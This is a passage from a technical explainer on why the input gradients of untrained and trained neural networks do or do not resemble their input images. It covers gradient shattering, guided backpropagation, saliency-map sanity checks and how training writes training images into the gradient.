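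Shattering also depends on normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues find that the coin-flip assumption holds on average with batch normalisation, which centres each unit's pre-activations so that the unit is on for about half the inputs. Without it, the gates for different inputs become more alike with depth, and by layer 50 each unit is either on for all inputs or off for all. The network is then nearly linear over those inputs, so its gradient varies little between them. The 24-layer network in the plot used centring. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports a related effect in random ReLU networks whose normalisation rescales activations without centring them. By depth 128, the activations for different inputs had merged into their common mean. So depth alone does not shatter gradients, and untrained networks without centring may show much less shattering.

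Balduzzi and colleagues also tested real images, using untrained convolutional networks with batch normalisation and batches of 256 pictures from CIFAR-10. They measured how many independent directions the input gradients of a batch span, compared with a batch of pure noise. This number rose with depth, and much faster in networks without skip connections. The test supports the theory less directly than the curve does, because randomly chosen photographs are not neighbouring inputs.

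### The 2026 repetition and the missing trained network

*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a paper mainly about consciousness, repeated the one-input experiment, using the random network as a model of a system that cannot yet make sense of its inputs. The network again had 24 hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, with centring before each ReLU and the means held fixed while the gradients were computed. Across random networks, gradients at neighbouring grid points were almost perfectly correlated at depth 2 and uncorrelated at depth 24. This confirms the original result, although both experiments have the same first author and nearly the same design.

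Balduzzi presents the random network as an extreme novice, in contrast to an expert, but he does not measure shattering in a trained network. Neither does the 2017 paper, which says that shattering should decrease during training and leaves its effect on training as an open question. So neither paper shows that shattering differs between trained and untrained networks.

Balduzzi also discusses trained networks elsewhere in the paper, where he asks how closely the logit gradient of an image classifier resembles a picture of a dog. He answers with the identity f(x) = ∇ₓf·x, which implies that if the network gives an image a high "dog" logit, the gradient of that logit has a large dot product with the image. But the identity holds for every ReLU network without biases, including random ones whose gradients look like noise. The dot product can be large because the gradient is long or because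 it points towards the image, so it is evidence of resemblance only after dividing by the lengths of both the gradient and the image.

### What skip connections change

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + W·relu(x) instead of W·relu(x). Networks built this way are called residual networks, or resnets. In the backward pass, part of the error signal travels along the skip connection without passing through any gates, and this part is the same for all inputs.

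In the path-counting model, each layer of a plain network multiplies the variance by 1 and the covariance by 1/2. In a residual network without normalisation, the skip connection adds 1 to both factors, so each layer doubles the variance and multiplies the covariance by 3/2. The correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially, reaching about 0.001 after 24 layers, and the gradient now explodes as well.

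Batch normalisation slows the fall considerably. The variance of the activations grows with each layer, and normalisation divides the growing signal back down before it enters the next set of weights. Later layers therefore add less and less compared with what the skip connections already carry. If one also multiplies each layer's contribution by a constant β, the correlation is roughly

1/√(1 + β²(L − 1))

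which approaches 1/(β√L) in deep networks. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1, while a plain network of that depth has practically none. Their plots of a 50-layer residual network show the same tendency, with more structure than white noise but less than a random walk.

Skip connections do not make the gradient look more like the image. The part of the error signal that bypasses all the gates consists of random output weights, so it adds the same noise pattern to every image's gradient. Two similar photographs have more similar gradients than they would without skip connections, but neither gradient resembles its photograph.

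### Static and shattering are different properties

The equal-variance result means that a gradient does not resemble its own input, while shattering means that gradients at similar inputs do not resemble each other. The gradient of a random linear network looks like static but does not shatter, because it is the same random vector for every image. The one-input test network could not show a gradient resembling its input, since a single number has no outlines or colours.

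Wide random ReLU networks of moderate depth behave almost linearly. Bubeck and colleagues show that the gradient of a wide random network with one hidden layer hardly changes when the input moves by much less than its own length. Bartlett and colleagues extend this to any fixed number of layers, provided the layers are wide enough. The noise-like gradient of such a network therefore stays almost the same when a photograph changes slightly.

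The reverse combination is also possible in theory. If a function depends only on the length of the image, its gradient is the image multiplied by a number. If that number switches erratically between positive and negative as the length changes, every gradient looks like its image or the image's negative, but two almost identical images can have opposite gradients.

Balduzzi and colleagues also built a ReLU network that starts out linear. They feed each layer both relu(x) and relu(−x) and give the two parts opposite weights, W and −W. Since relu(x) − relu(−x) = x, the layer computes Wx until training changes the weights so that they are no longer opposites. On CIFAR-10, these networks trained about as well as residual networks, even with almost 200 layers and no skip connections. Preventing shattering therefore seems to help training, but the untrained network's gradient still looks like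 noise.

Shattering can even mean that the gradient contains more information about the image. A shattered gradient changes with every small step in the input, so someone who knows the weights could in principle use it to tell neighbouring inputs apart.

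## When does an untrained network show the image after all?

The input gradient of a single-layer convolutional network can clearly show the outlines of a photograph even when the weights are random. Badger's statement that untrained networks preserve practically none of the input's features is therefore too strong, although it fits most deep networks. Many other published pictures in which an image seems to survive random weights are not plain input gradients. Some come from altered backward passes, and others from multiplying the gradient by the image and ignoring the signs.

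### A random filter that traces edges

Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3×3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at every position and sums the results (sum-pooling). Each pixel feeds nine ReLUs, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform region, all nine ReLUs have the same state, so every pixel there has the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and the derivative usually changes with it, whether or not the filter is trained.

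In a one-dimensional example, the signal is (1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3) and the filter is (1, −2, 0.5), which multiplies each value's left neighbour by 1, the value itself by −2 and its right neighbour by 0.5.

| Window | Filter response | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 | off |
| (1, 1, 3) | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 | on |
| (1, 3, 3) | 1 − 6 + 1.5 = −3.5 | off |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 − 6 + 1.5 = −1.5 | off |

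Only the gate centred on the fourth value opens, so the gradient is one copy of the filter at that position: (0, 0, 1, −2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). It shows where the step is, but not which side is brighter. The opposite filter, (−1, 2, −0.5), closes this gate and opens all the others. Away from the ends of the signal, the gradient is then 0.5 in the flat parts and 1.5, −1.5 and 1 around the step, so the edge appears on a grey background.

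In a flat region of brightness v, the first filter's response is −0.5v, which is negative for every positive v, so dark and bright regions look the same in the gradient. Centring the pixel values before they enter the network changes this. Subtracting 2 from the signal makes the left half negative, which opens the gates there. The gradient then becomes −0.5 in the left half and 0 in the right half, except at the ends and the step, so it shows areas as well as outlines.

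Weak edges can disappear from the gradient. With the first filter and the original positive values, brightness must more than double from left to right to open a gate, so a step from 1 to 1.2 leaves the gradient at zero.

The random signs that cancelled the image in fully connected networks do not cancel it here, because sum-pooling gives every position the same output weight. The edge map would still appear with many filters and random output weights, as long as each filter had the same output weight at all positions. The gradient would then be a weighted sum of edge maps and would still be constant in flat regions. A fully connected layer after the convolution gives each position its own random weight, so the signs can cancel the image again. Nie and colleagues used such a layer after 256 random 7×7 filters, and the gradient for their photograph of a cat was noise, which is compatible with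 sum-pooling producing an edge map.

### What more layers do

Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without analysing deeper networks, that "perhaps a similar principle applies for stacked convolutional layers." Part of their argument carries over. If every layer is a convolution that moves one pixel at a time, and the network ends in sum-pooling, then a large enough uniform region produces uniform gates at every depth and therefore a uniform gradient.

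But the region has to be larger in deeper networks. With one 3×3 layer, the derivative at a pixel depends on the surrounding 5×5 pixels. With L such layers, it depends on a square 4L + 1 pixels wide, or 65 pixels for 16 layers, and pooling makes the square wider still. Few parts of a photograph are uniform on that scale. Slight texture also switches gates in the upper layers, and the shattering that Balduzzi and colleagues measured suggests that such small differences can make the gradients of nearly identical patches unrelated. The outlines should therefore become harder to distinguish from noise as depth increases.

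The experiments are mostly consistent with this, though none isolates depth. The gradient of a random VGG-16 is noise, but VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, which would scramble an edge map regardless of depth. ResNet-50 averages over all positions before its last layer, and Nie and colleagues report that its pictures are broadly similar to VGG-16's, with additional grid-like textures that they tentatively attribute to skip connections.

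A single gradient of a deep random network may contain outlines of the image that are too faint to see. The evidence comes from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image to reduce the part of the gradient that changes erratically. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses Adebayo and colleagues' pictures of a bird and points out that randomising the network turns the SmoothGrad map into a noisy edge detector instead of complete noise. This is a judgement by eye about one picture, so it only weakly supports the conjecture about stacked layers.

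### Backward passes that redraw the image

Two popular visualisation methods change what the backward pass does at a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the first, DeconvNet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out what activates a unit in a network. They keep that unit's activation, set all others in its layer to zero and run the network's operations in reverse, using the stored pooling switches. They noted that the result resembles a small piece of the input because the switches are specific to that image.

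Springenberg and colleagues later combined DeconvNet's rule with the ordinary gradient's rule to create guided backpropagation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares the three rules, which differ as follows.

| Pre-activation | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | passes | passes | passes |
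| positive | negative | passes | blocks | blocks |
| negative | positive | blocks | passes | blocks |
| negative | negative | blocks | blocks | blocks |

Nie and colleagues found that both altered methods reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail in a random VGG-16. To explain this, they start with one image patch y of p values and a layer of N random filters w_i. Let V_i be the signal that reaches filter i from above, and g_i the filter's gate. The ordinary gradient for this patch is Σ V_i g_i w_i. The open filters share a component along y, but the random signs of V_i cancel it.

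Guided backpropagation replaces V_i with max(V_i, 0). With no negative coefficients left, the shared component adds up. If the filter weights and the signals are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance c², each filter contributes on average

(c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where the first factor is the average of max(V_i, 0) and the rest is the average of g_i w_i. The sum is therefore a rescaled copy of the patch plus a random remainder. Adding up the overlapping patches gives an approximate copy of the whole image. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖. In a real photograph the lengths differ, and dividing by them brightens the dark areas.

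Their argument also explains why guided backpropagation recovers the image in convolutional networks but not in fully connected ones. Under the same assumptions, the image component of the sum is √(N/p)/π times as long as the random remainder, where N is the number of filters or hidden units and p is the number of input values each one receives. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units treats the whole 224×224 colour photograph as one patch, so p is 150,528 and the ratio is 0.05. For 256 filters of 7×7 pixels and three colours, p is 147 and the ratio is 0.42, and the overlap between patches averages out more of the remainder. In the experiments, the convolutional network produced a recognisable cat and the fully connected one produced noise. Even with the photograph reduced to 64×64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

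DeconvNet ignores the forward gates, so the patch no longer selects the filters. The average of all random filters is zero, so without pooling, DeconvNet's picture in a random network is noise. Max-pooling restores the selection, because the largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from an open gate. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their small random network, the cat appeared in the DeconvNet picture. They suspect that imperfections in the selection cause the odd textures in such pictures.

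For deeper random networks, they argue that the signals arriving at the first layer are still approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so extra layers change little. Training, however, tunes the filters to particular patterns, and patches without these patterns do not open the gates. With guided backpropagation, a trained VGG-16 therefore drops parts of the background that a random VGG-16 reproduces.

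Nie and colleagues traced this loss of background by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and leaving the later layers random. More of the background disappeared as they loaded more trained convolutional layers, but loading the trained fully connected layers as well had almost no further effect. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda too slightly to notice, but enough that the trained network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient considerably but hardly affected the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet pictures.

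These pictures show that a random network's gates contain enough information to draw the photograph. They are not evidence that the network's input gradient resembles the image, because guided backpropagation does not compute the derivative of the loss or of a logit.

### Multiplying by the input and dropping the signs

Multiplying a noise gradient by the image can also make the gradient appear to show the image. Suppose a row of five pixels crosses a white stroke on a black background.

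| | Values | Times the image | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | | |
| Random gradient A | (0.7, −1.1, 0.4, −0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.4, −0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0) |
| Random gradient B | (−0.3, 0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 1.0) | (0, 0, −1.2, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 1.2, 0.8, 0) |

Both absolute maps highlight the stroke, although neither gradient is related to it. The signed products differ at both pixels of the stroke. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors in the same way and found that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when most of the image is black.

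Integrated gradients, another common method, also contains the image as a factor. It averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the photograph, and multiplies the average by the photograph minus the baseline.

Taking absolute values produces a misleading picture when the sizes follow the image and only the signs are random, as is the case after the multiplication. If the derivatives have the same spread at every pixel, their sizes are as noisy as their signs, so taking absolute values does not produce a picture.

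This was the main point of an early dispute about random networks. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) claimed that random and trained networks produce similar maps, both to the eye and by rank correlation. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the similarity came from the analysis. They examined integrated gradients on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

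Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero in any network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation between two networks' maps. In a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, two unrelated positive vectors that were both zero in half of their entries had a rank correlation above 0.8. When they left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values, the correlation between the trained and the randomised network's maps levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying a digit by two random vectors gave products with an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity was about what multiplying by the image alone would produce. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

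Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, try to repair gradient times input by comparing its maps for all the classes. Their method keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It blanks all other pixels. With 1,000 classes and random gradients, it would keep only one or two pixels in a thousand. In a trained network, the chosen class's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so its gradient is more strongly correlated with the input and the method keeps more of its map. On a trained VGG-19, the filtered maps were about as good as the originals, but re-initialising any layer made them almost blank.

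### The parameter-randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues test visualisation methods by comparing trained and random weights. They compute a map for a trained network, replace the weights of the top layer with random values, and compute the map again for the same image. They continue down through the layers, comparing each new map with the original, until the whole network is random. If the map stays the same throughout, it cannot explain anything the network has learned. In a second test, they retrain the network on randomly shuffled labels.

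For ImageNet they used a trained Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 blocks, including the biases and normalisation variables. They also used a convolutional and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without absolute values. For ImageNet they also used SSIM, which compares small patches of the two maps, and a measure that compares the orientations of edges.

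The maps behaved in three different ways:

- The plain gradient changed substantially. So did GradCAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer according to their gradients.
- Guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. In a further example, an X-ray of a skeleton, the pictures from a trained and a fully random Inception v4 were virtually indistinguishable.
- Gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the bird in the test photograph after several blocks of randomisation. The rank correlation of the absolute values and both structural measures also indicated a resemblance. Without absolute values, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

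The gap between the two rank correlations confirms, on a much larger network, Sundararajan and Taly's explanation that the image determines where the values in these maps are large in magnitude and the weights determine their signs.

Only the last step of the test is relevant to what an untrained network's gradient shows, because the lower layers keep their trained filters until then. The test also compares two maps with each other rather than with the photograph. Two gradients can differ because one of them shows the photograph or because both are unrelated noise.

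### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit and a trained network correctly relies on it, their maps will look alike even if the method depends on the weights. They therefore designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label.

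In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks, whereas the random ResNet-18 produced positive values over both pictures. This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. The result agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained filters remove parts of the image, and it does not contradict the finding that a random network redraws the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to distinguish between the methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it on their tasks. However, they judged the maps from displayed examples, without a numerical comparison.

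Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test rewards change. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If one map is independent noise, the covariance is close to zero and the measure reports almost no similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration illustrates the problem. When they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, all four measures averaged less than 0.002 in size. A method could therefore pass by producing noise for every network, and the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to being noisy.

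Their second objection concerns the order of randomisation. If the lower layers keep their trained weights, they still respond strongly to some regions and weakly to others, and these differences tend to survive random layers on top. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of equal size, with the activations in one at least ten times as large as those in the other. They calculate that the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a random unit. Skip connections preserve even more of these differences. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

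They also found that the randomisation test ranks methods differently from another test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the regions that each map marked as most important with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, although it does much worse in the randomisation test. This does not settle which test is right. Blurring removes edges, which most image classifiers need, so a method that only traces edges could also do well in the blurring test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred photographs are implausible inputs. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods.

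Neither of their objections explains why the image appears in maps from fully random networks. No trained layers remain at the last step, and noise can make two maps look different but cannot produce a picture of a cat. Their first objection does weaken the opposite inference, because a large change in the gradient is not evidence that the trained network's gradient showed the image.

Later work has kept the test but adjusted how it is used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists it and describes a variant that averages results over noisy copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test at every depth of randomisation, tabulates the similarity of the maps at full randomisation, and drops SSIM because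 of Binder and colleagues' criticism. But its rank correlation still uses absolute values, so the problem Sundararajan and Taly found remains.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the same criticism and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. It re-initialised only the last three layers of VGG-16, and the maps from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. All the convolutional layers were still trained, so this result is weak evidence of what SplitLRP would show in an untrained network.

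The result can still depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer with built-in explanation maps. After all the weights were randomised, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, against 0.10 by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. The maps contain no negative values and vary smoothly, so any two of them have a high cosine similarity, just as a mostly positive gradient does with any photograph.

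*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds the missing comparison with the input. For a weather model similar to GraphCast, it compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomised models, and both kinds of map with the input. It finds that the results for a forecast of Hurricane Laura are stable across 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and 50 with large errors. However, its maps come from integrated gradients, which already include the input as a factor. Applying the same design to the plain input gradients of image classifiers would directly measure how much more a trained network's gradient resembles the photograph than an untrained network's does.

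## Why does training put recognisable features into the gradient?

In a fully connected first layer, every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training image to each unit's weights. The backward pass ends by multiplying the error signal by these weights. The input gradient of a trained network therefore contains a weighted sum of its training images, plus whatever remains of the random starting weights. The current image's gates and error signal determine which training images contribute most to the sum.

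### A weighted sum of training images

When the network trains on an image x_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights W₁ is δ_t x_tᵀ, where δ_t is the layer's error signal. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the weights by −η δ_t x_tᵀ. After T steps, they are

W₁(T) = W₁(0) − η Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ

The input gradient at an image x is W₁(T)ᵀδ(x), where δ(x) is the trained network's error signal for x. Inserting the weights gives

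∇ₓL = W₁(0)ᵀδ(x) − η Σ_t ⟨δ_t, δ(x)⟩ x_t

where ⟨δ_t, δ(x)⟩ is the dot product of the two error signals. The first term is the leftover from initialisation, and the second is the learned part. The formula is exact for a new photograph as well as for a training image, and the layers above the first can be of any kind, because they affect it only through the error signals. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, make the same argument for hidden layers, where the activations of the layer below take the place of the images.

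The minus sign is consistent with the dark petals in Badger's flower pictures. If the network makes a similar error on a training daisy and on the current daisy, the dot product is positive and the formula subtracts the training daisy.

A weighted sum of training images can be practically any picture, even static, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 values each. The result therefore depends on the coefficients. Random coefficients would produce blurry clouds, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values and a random sum of photographs has the same property. For a flower to appear, many photographs of flowers must have coefficients of the same sign.

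### An example with four pixels

Suppose a classifier with no hidden layers or bias, p = σ(w·x), is trained on two images, (1, 1, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1) with label 0. The weights start at (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4), and each step uses the sum of the two losses with step size 1.

For the first image, w·x is 0.1, so p is 0.525 and the error p − y is −0.475. For the second, w·x is −0.3, so p is 0.426 and the error is 0.426. The step therefore adds 0.475 times the first image to w and subtracts 0.426 times the second, so the new w is about (0.775, 0.275, −0.326, −0.826).

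In the table below, "contrast" is the average of the first two weights minus the average of the last two. The last column gives the cosine between the weights and the difference between the two images, (1, 1, −1, −1).

| Steps | Weights | Contrast | Difference within each pair | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | (0.775, 0.275, −0.326, −0.826) | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
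| 2 | (1.034, 0.534, −0.566, −1.066) | 1.60 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | (2.90, 2.40, −2.40, −2.90) | 5.30 | 0.5 | 0.996 |

The difference of 0.5 within each pair never changes, because in each image the first two pixels have the same value and so do the last two. Training therefore cannot remove this part of the random initialisation. It becomes hard to see only because the contrast grows.

After one step, the input gradient is about (−0.20, −0.07, 0.08, 0.21) for the first image and (0.19, 0.07, −0.08, −0.20) for the second. Each gradient is negative where its image is bright and positive where it is dark. But the classifier still has only one template, so the gradient for the image (1, 0, 0, 0), which has one bright pixel, points in the same direction as the gradient for (1, 1, 0, 0), which has two.

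### Why the random signs stop cancelling

Consider again the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_j a_j relu(w_j·x), with output weights a_j of +1 or −1. In the untrained network, the active units' weights share a component along the image, but the random signs a_j cancel it. Suppose that training changes only the first layer, and let e_t be the output error on training image x_t. The error signal at unit j is then e_t a_j g_j(x_t), where g_j is the unit's gate. The unit's weights after training are

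w_j(T) = w_j(0) − η a_j Σ_t e_t g_j(x_t) x_t

To compute the gradient of f, the backward pass multiplies these weights by a_j a second time:

∇ₓf = Σ_j a_j g_j(x) w_j(0) − η Σ_t e_t n(x_t, x) x_t

n(x_t, x) is the number of hidden units that were on for x_t at step t and are on for x now. The sign a_j cancels in the learned part because a_j² = 1. Units with positive and negative output weights have learned opposite patterns, and the backward pass multiplies each pattern by a_j, which gives them the same sign.

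In a layer with 5,000 active units, random contributions with random signs typically add up to about 71 times the size of one contribution, while equal contributions add up to 5,000 times the size of one. Small changes to each unit's weights can therefore dominate the gradient even when the random weights are larger in every unit. Wide networks often train with smaller steps, which offsets part of this advantage. If the output weights are trained too, the product of unit j's output weight at step t and its final value replaces a_j², and this product stays positive as long as the weight keeps its sign.

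### How the present image's own layout appears

The gradient can be more specific than a blurred average of all training daisies because n(x_t, x) depends on the current image. Suppose one hidden unit is on only for daisies on the left of the frame, and another only for daisies on the right. Training then adds left-hand daisies to the first unit's weights and right-hand daisies to the second's. A new photograph with a daisy on the left turns on only the first unit, so its gradient shows a flower on the left. In the formula, the right-hand photographs have a coefficient of zero because they share no active unit with the new photograph.

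Random gates are much less selective. With Gaussian weights and no biases, the share of units that are on for both of two images at an angle θ is (180° − θ)/360°. This share is a half for identical images and a quarter for perpendicular ones, so a training image identical to the input counts only twice as much as an unrelated one. The learned part of the gradient therefore looks mostly like a difference between class averages. More specific pictures require gates that respond to particular features, or more layers.

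Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, call the dot product of two images' backward signals the pre-activation tangent kernel. They differentiate the network's output instead of the loss, so the coefficients in the weighted sum also include the two images' output errors. In an untrained deep network, this dot product shrinks with every layer in which the two images have different gates, as in the path-counting model of Balduzzi and colleagues. A deep network can therefore have large coefficients for a few very similar images and coefficients near zero for the rest. For many photographs of daisies to reinforce one another, training must also make them share gates in the upper layers.

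Convolution can reproduce the layout in finer detail. Each step adds to a filter the patches from all positions in the training image, each multiplied by the filter's error signal at that position. The backward pass then places copies of the filter all over the present image, multiplied by the error signals there. Write P_p(x_t) for the patch at position p, and δ_{c,p} for the error signal of filter c at that position. The learned part is

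−η Σ_t Σ_q Σ_p [Σ_c δ_{c,p}(x_t) δ_{c,q}(x)] · (P_p(x_t) placed at q)

A petal edge from the top left corner of a training photograph can thus appear at the bottom right of another photograph's gradient. The pieces come from the training images, and the current image's gates and error signals determine how they are arranged. This agrees with Mahendran and Vedaldi's AlexNet test, in which the pictures seemed to depend mainly on the stored gates and pooling switches.

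However, a 3×3 colour filter has only 27 weights, and patches from ordinary photographs vary in all 27 directions, so any such filter, even a noisy one, is a weighted sum of patches. Kang and colleagues trained AlexNet, which has larger first-layer filters, on ImageNet with ordinary backpropagation and with a method that estimates the backward signals from random noise. Both methods add multiples of training patches to these filters, and both produced filters that respond to oriented edges, but the noise-based method also left prominent salt-and-pepper patterns in its filters. Clean filters therefore need consistent error signals as well as orderly images.

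### Weight decay, momentum and Adam

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. The leftover after T steps is then

(1 − ηλ)^T W₁(0)ᵀδ(x)

The contributions of early training images shrink in the same way, so recent images count more.

Kang and colleagues trained AlexNet for 50 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9, and a step size that started at 0.005 and fell tenfold every ten epochs. With these settings, decay alone would shrink the random starting weights to about a quarter of their size. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) instead sets the decay in the first training step so that it removes the starting weights completely.

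Momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the next one, changes only the coefficients in the weighted sum of training images. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each entry of the averaged gradient by that entry's typical recent size, so the learned part of the weights is no longer an exact weighted sum of the images. If the only training image is (2, 1), plain gradient descent always moves the weights along (2, 1), but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount. The learned part still follows the images' layout, but dim pixels count for more than they would under plain gradient descent. A pixel that is zero in every training image keeps its starting weights even with Adam, because the gradient for those weights is always zero.

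### The leftover and the directions the data never vary in

If a direction v is perpendicular to every training image, the learned part has no component along it. So without weight decay, the input gradient's component along v depends entirely on the random starting weights, however long the network trains. The difference within each pair of pixels in the example above comes from the starting weights in this way.

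*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data confined to a small set of directions. Its network has d inputs and m hidden units. Training changes only the first-layer weights, which start with variance 1/d, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m.

No training image has a component outside the data's directions, so the weights in the other, unused directions affect neither the gates nor the training, and they remain independent random numbers. If half of the hidden units are on, the gradient's component along each unused direction has variance 1/(2d). When nearly all of the d directions are unused, this part of the gradient has a length of about 0.7 both before and after training.

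An image with d = 196,608 pixel values of around 1 has a length of about 443. If the trained network gives it an output of 5, a step of about 7 along the leftover brings the output to zero while adding only faint static to the picture. Adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered images, makes the data vary in these directions and so lets training reduce the leftover there.

Real photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction in pixel space, but much more in some directions than in others. In a linear model with squared loss, the time training takes to remove a given share of the random initial weights along a direction is inversely proportional to the data's variance in that direction. Fine detail from pixel to pixel varies far less than broad areas of light and dark, so training removes the finest noise last. This is a plausible reason why even trained networks'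 gradients look grainy. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere and learns them from all the patches, so it has no separate weights for a corner that is always black.

The size of the starting weights also matters. When they are smaller, the leftover is smaller and the network has to change its weights more, relative to their starting values, to fit the labels. Beaglehole and colleagues trained ReLU networks on an artificial task in which only five input values affect the label. With large starting weights and ordinary training, the first-layer weights stayed close to random and the gradients only slightly reflected the relevant inputs. They then fixed how far each layer moves per update, with large steps in the first layer and small steps in the others. The gradients matched the task much better, even with large starting weights. So a network can fit its training data without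 clear patterns in its gradient if most of the learning happens outside the first layer.

### Which patterns accumulate first

Shi and colleagues explain how training separates features that matter for the label from the background. In their model, each input is a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as lines and rectangles in a picture. A few of these patterns determine the label, which is +1 or −1, and the rest are background that occurs independently of it. The network's output starts at exactly zero, so all examples initially produce errors of the same size. The first training step then adds to a unit's weights roughly the average of label times input over the examples that turn the unit on. Patterns that occur more often with one label add up in this average, while background patterns largely cancel because they occur equally often with both.

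A simulation used 100 patterns, five of them relevant, and a network that took 500 input values. After one training step, some units' weights began to cluster around the sum of the relevant patterns, but a classifier trained on the hidden units reached only about 52 percent test accuracy. After the second step, the cosine between these weights and the sum exceeded 0.99, and test accuracy rose to about 100 percent. By the same logic, grass that appears behind all five kinds of flower should mostly cancel in a flower classifier, but grass that appears only behind daisies would become part of the daisy pattern.

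Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, follow the weights over a longer period. While all weights are tiny, the output stays close to zero and each unit mostly changes direction. With labels y_i of +1 and −1, a unit with a positive output weight turns towards

x_a(w) = Σ_{i: w·x_i > 0} y_i x_i

the sum of the positive images that turn it on minus the negative ones that do. A unit with a negative output weight turns the opposite way. Min and colleagues assume that images with the same label have positive dot products and images with different labels negative ones. They prove that each unit then ends up on for all images of one class and off for all images of the other, or off for every image.

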